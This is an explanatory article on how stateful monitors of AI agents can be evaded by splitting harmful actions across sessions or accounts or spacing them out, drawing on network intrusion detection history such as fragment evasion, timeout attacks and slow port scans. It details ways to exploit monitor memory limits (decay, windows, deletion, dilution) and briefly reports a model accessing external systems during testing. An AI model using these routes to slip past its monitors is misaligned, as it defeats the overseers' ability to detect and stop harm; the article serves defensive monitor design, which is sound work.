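# Evasion of stateful monitors by AI agents that split or space harmful actions

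## What a stateful monitor remembers and where its memory ends

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files, calling other software and sending messages, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Companies that supply or use agents therefore monitor them with other programs, which are often language models too. These monitors check what an agent reads, says and does, and raise an alarm or block an action when they find signs of harm. The practice grew out of intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that has searched logs and network traffic for break-ins since about 1980.

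The simplest monitor is stateless. It scores each action alone, compares the score with a limit and discards the score. A stateful monitor keeps some information from earlier actions and uses it to judge the next one. This matters because harm can be split across several actions. Reading a file and sending a message are each ordinary work, for example, but together they can amount to theft.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) formalizes the difference between stateless and stateful monitors for conversations with a language model. A stateless monitor computes a risk score g from each turn alone and compares it with a limit τ. A stateful monitor computes a score G from the turn and the conversation before it, and compares that with a separate limit θ. The paper defines the problem case as a conversation that breaks the rules as a whole, where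 g stays below τ at every turn but G reaches θ at some point. Which conversations fit this definition depends on τ. If τ were low enough, a stateless monitor would catch these conversations too, but it would also flag many harmless ones.

A stateful monitor is the obvious answer to harmful actions carried out in pieces. How its designers set up its memory determines whether it still works when the pieces go to different sessions or identities (splitting) or have quiet gaps between them (spacing).

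### Four choices

The designer of a stateful monitor has to decide what counts as evidence, which identifier to store it under, how long to keep it, and how much of it should trigger a response.

Evidence can be almost anything a program can turn into a number. *FinHarness* (2026), a monitor for agents that handle money, checks each request for signs such as large sums, risky products and coercive or urgent wording, and gives each sign a fixed value between 0 and 1. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents in general, records whether an action broke a rule. An older approach measures how unusual the behavior is. *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) describes an intrusion detector that compared a user's recent commands and file accesses with the same user's long-term habits. Unusualness is an imperfect sign of harm, and Javitz and Valdes concede that a user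 who routinely exploited a flaw to gain extra privileges would look normal to the detector.

A monitor's key is the name under which it files evidence. For AI agents the key is often the session, one continuous conversation or run, after which the agent's context (the text it is working from) starts empty. Wider keys include the account, the network address and the whole organization. NIDES kept separate profiles for users, groups, remote machines and the system overall. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the session as its key. Its monitor keeps a list of the effects it has already blocked, so that an agent cannot get the same effect by rewording the request or switching tools. The list covers only that session.

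How long to keep the evidence is a choice between two mechanisms, or a mixture of them. A window is a fixed stretch, say the last five scores or the last 30 days, within which everything counts and beyond which nothing does. Decay shrinks the old score a little at every step:

new score = decay factor × old score + new evidence

The decay factor lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the monitor is stateless, and at 1 past evidence keeps its full weight. For values in between, the score shrinks when a step brings no new evidence. *FinHarness* uses both a decaying session score and a window over the last five step scores.

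Javitz and Valdes preferred decay to a window for three reasons. Decay takes less computation and storage, because the program multiplies one stored number instead of storing and recounting past values. Any window length would be arbitrary, because nothing in the data marks where the past ends. They also wanted older behavior to count gradually less. For most measures they set the half-life at about 100 log records, so a record 200 places back has a quarter of the newest one's weight. For the volume of activity they used clock time, with half-lives of 1, 10 and 60 minutes.

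A score that decays with time shrinks when no activity is recorded, but a score that decays with each new record does not. This is why the NIDES designers counted age in records for measures that had to carry over nights and weekends. Many harmless records shrink a record-based score but not a time-based one. This is one form of dilution, in which harmful actions weigh less because so many harmless ones surround them.

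The threshold is the score that triggers a response, which need not be an alarm. *SafeHarness* computes the share of recent actions that broke a rule. Once that share passes the threshold, 0.3 by default, a language model checks every later action. The share covers only recent actions because a burst of violations late in a long, otherwise clean session would barely raise a share computed over the whole session.

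### Five small actions

Suppose a harmful task takes five actions, a monitor scores each at 0.2, and the alarm goes off at 0.8. Assume for now that the scores don't decay.

| Key | Where the five actions take place | Final scores | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (stateless) | Anywhere | 0.2 each | No |
| Session | One session | 1.0 | Yes, at the fourth action |
| Session | Two sessions, three and two | 0.6 and 0.4 | No |
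| Account | Two sessions of one account | 1.0 | Yes, at the fourth action |
| Account | Two accounts, three and two | 0.6 and 0.4 | No |

The actions and the evidence are the same in every row. Only the filing changes, and it decides the outcome.

The nearest boundary of a monitor's memory is the end of the session, and many agent monitors follow only a single session. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, complains that AI agent security "still resets to zero every session". That fits these monitors but is too strong for the whole field, since some monitors keep records for each account or across accounts.

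A monitor that files records by account can't, by that alone, connect actions spread across several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can open new accounts at will. To catch the series in the last row of the table, a monitor needs linking, which means establishing that records filed under different keys belong to one actor or one task. Even perfect linking inside one company would leave a gap when a series spans several providers, because no single provider holds all of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a report on accounts the company has banned, observes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that the people behind it may use different AI models at different points in their work.

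The remaining limit is time. If all five actions are put back in one session, one straight after another, a score with a decay factor of 0.9 reaches 0.82, just enough to set off the alarm. With a factor of 0.8, it reaches 0.67 and the alarm does not go off. Quiet steps between the actions would lower both figures. Mathematicians can prove how much a decaying score can miss. A window has the same limit but is cruder, because evidence counts in full until the day it drops out.

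### Why a monitor cannot keep everything and use a low threshold

Filing everything under the widest key, never letting it decay and setting a low alarm threshold, as the table seems to suggest, would eventually make the monitor flag every active account. Harmless actions also raise the score, so it would end up measuring how much people use the product. Suppose the monitor wrongly gives 0.2 to one harmless action in a hundred. If scores never decay, an account reaches a threshold of 0.8 after four such mistakes, which takes 400 actions on average. A busy agent can perform that many in a day. With a threshold of 0.4, it takes 200 actions on average.

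Brown and colleagues had six people attack successive versions of their monitor for two months. One of the two faults this exposed was that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused many false positives. The repaired version removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious examples. Mishra and colleagues found a related problem in CoSafe, an existing set of test conversations. Every harmful conversation in it has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn, so a program that only counts turns classifies every conversation correctly. A running score can appear to work well on such data just because it grows with the length of the conversation.

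When attacks are rare, even a monitor that makes few mistakes can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, a monitor with 80% recall catches 80 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Perfect recall would raise that share only to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would help far more, leaving 80 true alarms and about 100 false ones.

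Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument from Bayes' theorem. Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. The probability that an alarm is real is

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

When intrusions are rare, P(not I) is close to 1, so the false alarm rate P(A | not I) mostly determines what share of alarms are real. Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. A detector that misses nothing would still need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real, and at a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

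The installation is hypothetical, and Axelsson says that the probabilities are subjective. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on them very much, and current false positive rates are far above 1 in 100,000. Brown and colleagues report that, with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same refusal rate. At that rate, the monitor would refuse something in about 14,700 of every million harmless conversations, and attacks in real traffic are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred.

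Part of Axelsson's case rests on the limits of human patience. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, although nobody had run such experiments in computer security at the time. Unlike in 2000, a language model can now read 10,000 alarms overnight without getting bored, but the outcome then depends on this second reader's errors. Suppose it confirms 80% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. It would confirm 64 true alarms and 100 false ones, and miss 16 attacks that the first monitor caught. An investigator could work with that list, but it is a poor basis for closing accounts automatically.

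Azarafrooz tested, on a small scale, whether a capable model could read the complete record of every session instead of relying on the scores. One reader received every incoming message from all sessions in order, and another judged each session separately. Both lost roughly half their recall when the test moved to attacks rewritten so that no single session revealed them. The text fitted easily into the model's context window, so lack of space does not explain the loss. A third reader, which kept only the 50 highest-ranked fragments, was the only one whose recall held up. The test used one family of models, unpolished prompts and two sets of 54 scenarios each. Its results cast doubt on simply giving a monitor the complete record, but they are too limited to show how good a ranked memory can be.

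Cost has the same effect. Wang and colleagues assume that reviewing every event closely would be too expensive and too slow. In their system, fixed rules handle most actions, 13.8% go on to a language model, and 1.37% get the most thorough investigation.

Privacy, as well as statistics, limits what a monitor can remember. Anthropic says it keeps customers' data for its strongest models because some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests". The retention period for business customers was 30 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company then talked to more than 100 enterprise customers, and that many of them, especially in regulated industries, found the models hard to use on those terms. That article's headline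 overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* page keeps the standard policies in place. The page introduces an alternative, in phases from fall 2026, that lets the monitoring data stay in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Under this alternative, automated systems analyze "a rolling window of traffic", according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

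Axios adds that OpenAI is testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions while keeping the company's promise to retain no data, and that sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Both companies evidently want some memory. An Anthropic staff member quoted in The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* said that anomalous activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour". The companies are negotiating who holds the records and for how long, and records that stay with each customer may be harder to link when the same actor appears at two customers.

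### A person with an agent, or an agent alone

A divided series of actions can come from a person who uses agents to do harm and hides the purpose from the agents, the monitor or both. It can also come from an agent that pursues something harmful that nobody asked for.

Most public evidence concerns people who use agents to cause harm. This includes the threat reports that Wang and colleagues summarize, one of which describes a single operator who used a coding agent against at least seventeen organizations. There is less evidence about agents that act unasked. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and that the company then tightened its sandboxing and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The incident is a reason to take agents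 that act unasked seriously, but it does not establish that agents split or space their actions to keep a monitor's score low.

What a monitor should collect depends on whether the harmful goal comes from a person or from the agent itself. Azarafrooz argues for prioritizing incoming prompts over logs because information about an attacker's goal can be lost but not gained on the way from goal to prompt to action to log. That argument holds when a person has to type the request. When an agent acts unasked, the prompt may be entirely innocent, and the evidence has to come from the agent's reasoning and actions.

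Whether the attacker is a person or an agent also affects how well the monitor's key, the identifier it uses to group actions, links the steps of a plan. A person can open a second account and still remember the plan. An agent inside a company usually works under whatever identity its operator gave it, and its context starts empty with each session. A plan that outlasts the session must therefore be stored somewhere a defender can watch, such as a memory store, a shared file or a database entry. Findings about people who spread work over many accounts therefore apply only partly to agents acting alone.

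## Packet fragments and network intrusion detection, 1998 to today

The internet routinely splits messages into pieces, so the builders of network monitors faced the problem of divided attacks early. Their monitors had to reassemble the pieces, and in 1998 two researchers showed that four popular products could not do so reliably.

A computer sends data in packets, small blocks that each carry a destination address and part of the content. Packets can take different routes, so they sometimes arrive out of order, and some never arrive. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) numbers the data so that the receiving machine can restore the order and the sender can resend whatever is missing. Beneath TCP, the Internet Protocol (IP) can cut a packet into smaller fragments when a link along the route cannot carry it whole, marking each fragment with its place in the original. Reassembly means restoring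 the original data from these packets and fragments.

A network intrusion detection system copies the packets that pass one point, often the link between an organization and the internet, and searches them for attacks. In the late 1990s most commercial products looked for fixed strings, such as the name of a web server script with a known flaw. Searching each packet separately misses a string that is split between two packets, which can happen by accident, so the monitor has to reassemble the data itself. It keeps a record for each open connection, containing the addresses of the two machines, the position each has reached in the sequence numbering, and any data that arrived early. Every packet identifies its connection, which lets the monitor match it to the right record.

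### Reading the traffic from outside

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that a network intrusion monitor is unreliable even when it receives every packet. A packet's effect depends on how the receiving machine handles it, which the monitor can only predict. The monitor is usually elsewhere on the network, so a packet that reaches it may never reach the target. The target may also discard packets because it has run out of memory.

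Operating systems also differ in how they handle overlapping fragments that carry different data for the same position. Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while several Unix systems sometimes preferred the newer. A monitor can't determine which data the receiving computer kept unless it can identify that computer's operating system. Ptacek and Newsham call such a case ambiguous because the monitor needs information beyond the packets to resolve it.

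An attacker can exploit a disagreement in either direction between the monitor and the receiving machine about which packets to accept. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiving machine rejects. The monitor's copy then contains extra data, which can break up the string it is searching for. In an evasion attack, the receiving machine accepts a packet that the monitor rejects, so the monitor's copy is missing data. Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion but makes evasion easier, and making it more lenient does the reverse. To prevent both, the monitor must be exactly as strict as the receiving machine, and strictness differs from one machine to the next.

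A denial of service attack crashes or overloads the monitor. A passive monitor only reads copies of the traffic, so it "fails open", meaning that the traffic, including the rest of the attack, continues when the monitor stops working. A good firewall "fails closed", which means that traffic stops when the firewall does. The monitor is also easier to overload than the machines it protects, because it has to follow all of their connections at once. The attack can overload its memory, processor, disk or network interface.

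A TCP connection can stay silent indefinitely and still be open, so memory is a problem for the monitor even without a flood. If the monitor keeps a record of every silent connection, it eventually runs out of memory. If it deletes records after a set time, it loses any string it has only partly read. Ptacek and Newsham describe an attacker who waits for that deletion between packets. They call this the "Sneakers" attack, after a film in which Robert Redford gets past an alarm system in a similar way. This is the simplest form of spacing, because only the timing of the packets changes. An attacker can also make the monitor delete records sooner by opening so many other connections that it has to discard old records to make room.

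Receiving machines, like monitors, discard incomplete sets of fragments after a while. A monitor that discards them sooner than the receiver is open to evasion, but a longer timeout isn't always safer, because a monitor that keeps them longer than the receiver is open to insertion.

### Four products and one known attack

To test the argument, Ptacek and Newsham sent one well-known web server attack past four intrusion detection products, changing only how packets carried it. A target machine running FreeBSD showed what a real recipient would have read. All four products detected the attack when it arrived in ordinary packets. The table counts two groups of tests from their results, excluding tests they could not run.

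| Product | Attacks detected when sent in fragments | Kinds of invalid packet wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| RealSecure | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| NetRanger | 0 of 6 | 1 of 2 |
| SessionWall-3 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| Network Flight Recorder | 0 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

Ptacek and Newsham concluded that a skilled attacker could completely evade every intrusion detection system they tested. SessionWall-3 had the strictest checks and rejected all the invalid packets, but it missed attack data in a valid packet that the target accepted.

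The counts do not rank the systems, because a single fault can make a system fail a whole group of tests. Network Flight Recorder, for instance, could reassemble fragments, but its string search did not work on TCP data that arrived in fragments. It was also a beta version of a general monitoring engine rather than a finished intrusion detector. NetRanger needed its own expensive hardware, so the two researchers tested another organization's copy over the internet and had to skip many tests.

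Some of the faults were so basic that Ptacek and Newsham suspected nobody had tested the products in depth. Better programming could fix those faults but not the ambiguous cases, where the monitor lacks information.

A monitor could treat any strange packet as suspicious and raise an alarm. Ptacek and Newsham consider this better than nothing, but an administrator would learn from such an alarm only that some attack may be under way. The alarm would also often be false, because ordinary networks carry a fair amount of highly unusual but harmless traffic, including overlapping fragments with inconsistent data, as Handley, Paxson and Kreibich point out in *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001).

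### Removing the ambiguity

A monitor can handle an ambiguous packet by following every possible reading in parallel, as long as there are few of them. Handley and colleagues give an example in which eight packets supply two candidates for each of four letters, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible words. Twenty such letters would make more than a million. An attacker or a faulty machine can therefore produce more readings than the monitor can follow.

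Handley and colleagues instead proposed a traffic normalizer, a device that rewrites incoming packets before they reach the monitor or the protected machines. If two conflicting versions of the same data arrive, the normalizer can replace the second with the first. The monitor and the receiving machine then get the same data, so it no longer matters which version the machine would have kept.

The researchers looked for the ambiguities by examining each field of the packet headers, which hold addresses, numbering and other control information. They covered IP, TCP and two related protocols and came up with 73 normalizations, of which their program, norm, performed 54. On a PC costing less than $1,000, norm processed about 100,000 packets a second from a recording of ordinary traffic. The test ran in memory, without receiving or sending packets, but the researchers judged norm fast enough for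 a link carrying 100 megabits a second in each direction. When they shuffled packet fragments over a wider range, throughput fell from 86 to 41 megabits a second.

Besides slowing traffic, a normalizer can change details that legitimate users sometimes rely on. Every IP packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. A normalizer can raise low counters so that packets don't expire between the monitor and the target. But this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that works by letting the counter reach zero, and if a routing loop passes through the normalizer, packets may circulate forever. Handley and colleagues leave such choices to each site.

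Some ambiguities remain after normalization. TCP lets a sender mark data as urgent, and the receiving program may read the same packet as "robot" or "root", depending on a setting. Both readings are correct, so the normalizer cannot resolve the ambiguity. Handley and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice. The applications they know of keep one setting for a whole connection, so the monitor needs to follow only two readings.

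Active mapping, a method published in 2003, profiles the network's layout and how each protected machine handles ambiguous packets. The monitor then uses this profile to interpret traffic to each machine as that machine would. This adds little work while the monitor is running and, because it leaves the traffic unchanged, avoids the side effects of rewriting packets.

This method depends on profiles that are accurate and stay accurate. Handley and colleagues had considered a database of this kind two years earlier and doubted whether a large site could build one. They also worried that the monitor would need a model of every variant of every operating system and application in use. A software update or a new route inside the network can make a correct profile wrong, and the monitor would then apply the wrong rules with no sign of an error.

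### Connections that are already open

Two machines agree on starting numbers and options only when they open a TCP connection. A monitor that starts while the connection is open has missed this exchange and may be unable to interpret what follows. Handley and colleagues call this the cold start problem. It recurs because operators occasionally have to restart monitors to change settings or recover memory. An attacker who keeps a connection open long enough can expect it to span a restart, and a bug may let the attacker force one.

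Neither simple policy works well. The TCP scrubber, an earlier device similar to a normalizer, accepted only connections it had followed from the beginning, so a restart cut off all legitimate connections in progress. The opposite policy, opening a record for any unfamiliar packet, would let an outsider fill the memory by sending packets from connections that don't exist.

Their solution is to query the protected machine, which keeps track of its own connections. When a packet arrives from outside for a connection the normalizer has no record of, the normalizer strips out the packet's content and forwards the rest. If the connection exists, the machine replies with an acknowledgment, and the normalizer opens a record. If not, the machine sends a refusal or nothing, and the normalizer stores nothing. The sender receives no confirmation of the removed content, so it sends that content again.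 The normalizer uses a similar query to determine when it can safely delete a record. After a message that ends a connection abruptly, it keeps the record until the receiving machine's reply proves that the connection has closed.

The query can't recover everything the two machines agreed on at the start of their connection. One option, which fast long-distance connections need for good performance, affects which packets the receiver will accept. Handley and colleagues knew of no fully reliable way to infer it afterwards. A site can avoid the ambiguity only by forbidding the option, which slows those connections, or by storing the normalizer's records where they will survive a restart.

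### Keeping the memory from filling

Normalizers and monitors both need memory to hold data that arrives early until the missing part comes and they can analyze it in order. Paxson's intrusion detection system, Bro, stored such data until it ran out of memory, and then failed. *Robust TCP Stream Reassembly In the Presence of Adversaries* (Dharmapurikar and Paxson, 2005) describes hardware designed to degrade gradually instead.

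They first measured how much memory legitimate traffic needs, using packet headers recorded at five sites, each with about 3,000 to 50,000 machines. The sites included universities, a research laboratory and a company. Gaps in the sequence numbers were common, affecting up to about a fifth of connections at some sites. But most gaps closed within a hundredth of a second, and the data held until they closed never took up more than 600 kilobytes at any site. At least 95% of the affected connections had only one gap open at a time. Some of the recordings were short and probably understate the number of gaps, but a longer one from Munich, which avoided this problem, gave broadly similar results.

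Because legitimate connections need so little storage, the hardware can store data for only one gap per connection and drop packets that would open more. The sender then resends the dropped packets, so an unusual connection becomes slower but does not break. This works only if the hardware is in the path of the traffic, since a monitor that only reads copies can't force a packet to be resent. Some data can still go uninspected, because the hardware closes the gap and releases the stored data without inspection if the missing packet has reached its destination by another route.

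An allowance for each connection does not stop an attacker who opens a few gaps in each of many connections. Each connection then looks almost normal, so it is hard to tell which ones to drop. This form of splitting targets the monitor's memory rather than its search for strings. Dharmapurikar and Paxson conclude that careful design can greatly reduce the damage but not eliminate it. They measure the remaining risk by the number of machines an attacker must control before the harm to legitimate connections exceeds a limit chosen in advance. This measure is useful for a defense that can be beaten with enough resources, but the protection depends on how easily the attacker can obtain more machines.

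### How much of the problem remains

Varghese, Fingerhut and Bonomi (2006) report in *Detecting Evasion Attacks at High Speeds without Reassembly* that routine product tests had come to include the evasion methods of 1998, and that industry standards required a monitor to keep state for a million connections. They considered the memory and processing needed for reassembly and normalization to be obstacles at speeds above 10 gigabits a second, and proposed detecting evasion attempts without full reassembly. Juan, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) built a tool that turns recorded traffic into many ambiguous variants, which testers can use to check how a monitor handles them.

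The 1998 scores are therefore weak evidence about products on sale now. Vendors can fix a monitor that fails to reassemble fragments, and they have had many years to do it. Ambiguity is harder to remove because a monitor that reads copies of packets has to predict what another machine will do with them. It can still be wrong wherever it has neither a normalizer in front of it nor an up-to-date profile of that machine.

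### What carries over to AI agents

A monitor that reads an AI agent's trajectory has a similar problem. It receives the agent's commands and their output, but a command's effect depends on the machine that runs it. The effect of running a script by name, for example, depends on what the script contains when it runs. The network remedies have rough counterparts. A gateway between the agent and its tools can execute exactly the version of an action that the monitor reviewed, as a normalizer delivers the version it passed to the monitor. Like a normalizer, the gateway would block some legitimate work if its rules were strict enough to remove every ambiguity. A monitor can also collect evidence on the machine where the action takes effect.

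The problem of limited memory carries over most directly to monitors of AI agents, which also have to discard old evidence. An attacker can try to wait for that or hasten it, for instance by filling a detector's memory with duplicates. If the monitor only reads logs, the agent continues unmonitored when the memory is full. A monitor that has to approve each action can slow the agent down instead, but an attacker may then be able to stop legitimate work by overloading it.

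Packet reassembly has no good counterpart in monitoring AI agents. Packets follow a written standard, so Handley and colleagues could go through the headers field by field and list possible ambiguities. Each packet's header shows which connection it belongs to and where its data fits in that connection. Given the receiving machine's rules, there is usually one correct way to put the data together. The parts of a harmful task carry no such labels. A person or an agent can divide the task in countless ways, the parts may make sense in any order, and each part may also belong to some innocent task. Even a monitor with unlimited memory and an exact record of every effect would have to infer which actions belong together.

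## Slow port scans

A monitor has to infer a port scan from a series of network connections, because any one of them, seen alone, could be harmless. Whoever is scanning decides how much time passes between connections.

A port is a numbered channel on which a computer offers a service. Web servers, for example, usually listen on port 80. A port scan is a series of connection attempts that reveals which machines on a network exist and what services they run. Intruders often scan a network before attacking it, though some search engines also scan to find web servers. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes a laboratory that blocked scanners automatically. The laboratory said that when the blocking failed, an attacker usually broke into one of its machines within a few hours, rather than the days to weeks it took when the blocking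 worked.

### Counting contacts within a fixed time

The first published scan detector was part of the Network Security Monitor of 1990, which flagged any source that contacted more than 15 different machines within a set time. In 2004, Snort, a free intrusion detection program, flagged by default any source that contacted five different addresses within 60 seconds.

Because a rule of this kind measures speed, a scanner that waits long enough between contacts never reaches the limit, however many machines it tries. The rule can also flag harmless programs that work fast, such as the crawlers that collect web pages for search engines.

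A longer window catches slower scans but also flags more harmless sources. A harmless source that contacts one new machine an hour never exceeds a limit of 15 in a one-minute window, but it does in a one-day window.

Paxson's Bro used better evidence, counting only failed connections for common services such as the web and email. A scanner constantly tries addresses where nothing answers, which someone who knows the network seldom does. Bro still needed a high limit, which was 100 addresses by default and 20 at the two sites that Jung and colleagues studied.

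### Keeping unusual events longer

A fixed window keeps every event for the same length of time, so most of what it holds is ordinary traffic. *Practical Automated Detection of Stealthy Portscans* (Staniford, Hoagland and McAlerney, 2002) instead describes a system that kept events longer the more unusual they were.

The first part of the system estimated from past traffic how often each combination of addresses and ports occurred. It scored a packet x by its rarity:

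anomaly score = −log P(x)

With logarithms to base 2, a kind of packet that makes up a thousandth of the traffic scores about 10, and one that makes up a millionth scores about 20. The second part, called Spice, stored the high-scoring packets and looked for groups among them, such as packets that shared a source or went to neighboring addresses. It searched for good groupings with simulated annealing, a method that tries random changes and at first accepts some that make the result worse, so it doesn't settle too early on a poor answer.

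Spice could collect packets for days or weeks and could in principle group packets from several sources. It needed a good deal of computation, and Jung and colleagues considered it much more complex than their own method. It also kept a scanner's packets for long only if they were unusual. Probes of a popular service on busy machines look ordinary, so Spice soon discarded them, but it kept harmless unusual packets for a long time.

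### A test with no clock in it

Jung and colleagues removed time from the calculation. Their detector, the threshold random walk, uses a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test has no fixed sample size, and after each observation it either produces a decision or continues to the next observation.

The observations are a source's first contacts with each address on the protected network. Each contact succeeds or fails, and further contacts with the same address don't count. The test compares two hypotheses, that the source is harmless and that it is a scanner, by keeping a likelihood ratio for each source. The ratio starts at 1, and every new contact multiplies it by

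P(outcome | scanner) / P(outcome | harmless)

The paper's settings assume that a harmless source succeeds with probability 0.8 and a scanner with probability 0.2. A failure therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a success multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

Two bounds end the test. They depend only on the error rates that the operator wants, here a detection probability of 0.99 and a false alarm probability of 0.01:

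upper bound = 0.99 / 0.01 = 99

lower bound = (1 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.01) = 1/99

The detector classifies the source as a scanner if the ratio reaches 99 or more, and as harmless if it falls to 1/99 or less. Four failures in a row take the ratio to 4, 16, 64 and 256, so the fourth triggers the alarm. The calculation doesn't include time, so the result is the same whether the four failures take a second or a month. If a success comes after the second failure, the ratio goes 4, 16, 4, 16, 64, 256, and the alarm comes at the sixth contact. With these settings, the detector reaches a decision when failures outnumber successes by four, or successes outnumber failures by four.

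In Wald's argument, a scanner is at least 99 times as likely as a harmless source to produce any given series of outcomes that ends at the upper bound. Adding up the probabilities of all such series shows that the detection probability is at least 99 times the false alarm probability. The detection probability can't exceed 1, so the false alarm probability can't exceed 1/99, or about 1.01%. The same reasoning at the lower bound limits the chance of missing a scanner to 1/99.

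The test would actually be somewhat more accurate under these assumptions, because the ratio moves in jumps and ends at 256 instead of 99. The exact chance of flagging a harmless source is 1 in 257. The jumps also make the test slower. It needs an average of 6.6 contacts to classify a scanner, compared with 5.4 under Wald's approximation, which ignores the jumps.

The logarithm of the ratio is a running score that never decays with time. Harmless activity lowers the score, which keeps it from flagging every busy source. A source that succeeds four times out of five drifts steadily away from the alarm threshold, however active it is.

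The test is quick because a failed connection is strong evidence. If scanners succeeded 40% of the time instead of 20%, the test would need a predicted average of 11.8 contacts instead of 5.4. A sign only 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else would have to appear 26 times in a row to reach the same bound. Many of the signs a monitor of AI agents can use are probably closer to this weaker kind, since honest agents also routinely read files and send messages.

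### Results at two laboratories

Jung and colleagues ran the test on 24 hours of recorded connections from each of two research laboratories in Berkeley. The larger, LBL, had about 6,000 machines across about 130,000 addresses, and ICSI had about 200 machines on 512 addresses. The table compares the test with Bro and Snort on the same records.

| Detector | Scanners flagged at LBL (of 813) | Harmless sources flagged at LBL (of 2,811) | Average addresses contacted before the alarm at LBL | Scanners flagged at ICSI (of 243) |
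|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold random walk | 780 | 30 | 4.1 | 241 |
| Bro | 121 | 0 | 21.4 | 7 |
| Snort | 91 | 57 | 14.1 | 7 |

None of the three detectors flagged a harmless source at ICSI. At LBL, nearly all of the test's 30 false alarms came from crawlers or from proxies, which relay traffic for many users. In Snort's slowest detection, its time limit let a scanner contact 369 addresses before being flagged.

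The comparison favors the new test because most of the scanner labels at LBL relied on nearly the same property that the test measures. Nobody knew for certain which sources were scanners. Bro had flagged 121 of the 813 sources counted as scanners, and the researchers labeled the other 692 as likely scanners because at least 80% of the machines each one contacted had failed to answer. They call their argument "nearly circular", but support it by showing that these sources resembled known scanners in other ways, such as the number of dead addresses they tried.

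The 121 sources that Bro flagged are firmer evidence. The test caught all of them after an average of four addresses, while Bro needed 21. The test was faster than the theory predicts because real scanners' connection attempts failed more often than the rate set in the test.

It is harder to judge from these records how the test handles very slow scans. The researchers left out every source that contacted fewer than four addresses, because the test needs at least four to classify a source. At LBL, this removed more than 54,000 sources whose contacts had mostly failed. Many may have been visitors who made a single mistake, but a scanner that tried three addresses a day would also have been removed. The test also missed 5 of 32 known web worms (programs that spread by scanning for new victims) at LBL, because those worms had contacted too few machines by the end of the day. A detector that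 ignores timing needs records that last as long as the scan, and these covered one day.

Better detection also gave LBL more alarms than it could act on, because its blocking system could not handle thousands of new blocks a day. The test flagged about 14,000 sources there in one day, including sources of worms and other traffic to forbidden ports. Jung and colleagues left open how to choose which scanners were worth blocking. They also warned that an attacker can get an innocent source blocked by forging its address on a connection attempt. LBL dealt with this by keeping a list of important outside machines that it would never block.

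### How time gets back in

The formula does not include time, but a program that applies it has to store a ratio, a verdict and a list of contacted addresses for every source. Delays can affect the result if the program deletes those records.

In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) examined the version that came with Bro 1.4. By default, it deleted a source's ratio half an hour after the last update and a verdict after an hour. A slow enough source would therefore start again from 1 at every contact, just as it would under a fixed window. When they switched off all the deletions, the program needed more than a gigabyte of memory for a university network with 156 addresses, which almost 480,000 outside sources had tried to reach within two weeks. They concluded that the default saved memory but reduced accuracy. For their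 own experiments, they made verdicts permanent and kept ratios for a day to catch stealthier scanners.

Discarding old records also caused false alarms. The test should count only a source's first contact with each address, but the program deleted its record of each contact after half an hour. Software that kept retrying a switched-off laptop could then receive another factor of 4 for the same failure. With that setting, the program flagged 5,071 sources, and Alsaleh and van Oorschot estimate that 2,383 were harmless. When it kept the records for a day, it flagged 57, of which 11 were harmless. The other detections also fell, from 2,688 to 46, so most of them had depended on counting repeated contacts too.

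The test also assumes that harmless sources rarely fail to connect. This did not hold on the university network, where users ran services on their own machines and moved, closed or switched them off. Across ten combinations of settings, 19% to 50% of the flagged sources were false alarms. Alsaleh and van Oorschot proposed also keeping a list of services that the network has recently offered, and no longer counting a failed connection to a listed service against the source. With a list that covered a week, false alarms fell by 77% on average. On a second university network, where most users could not install software, fewer than 1% of flagged sources were clear false alarms even without the list.

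Long records are useful only if each one still refers to the same source. Jung and colleagues record evidence by internet address, and they acknowledge that several machines can share an address and that a machine's address can change. A scanner that gets a new address starts with no recorded failures. Whoever receives the old address may have the scanner's failed connections counted against them, which becomes more likely the longer the detector keeps its records. The test was also not designed for scans split among several sources.

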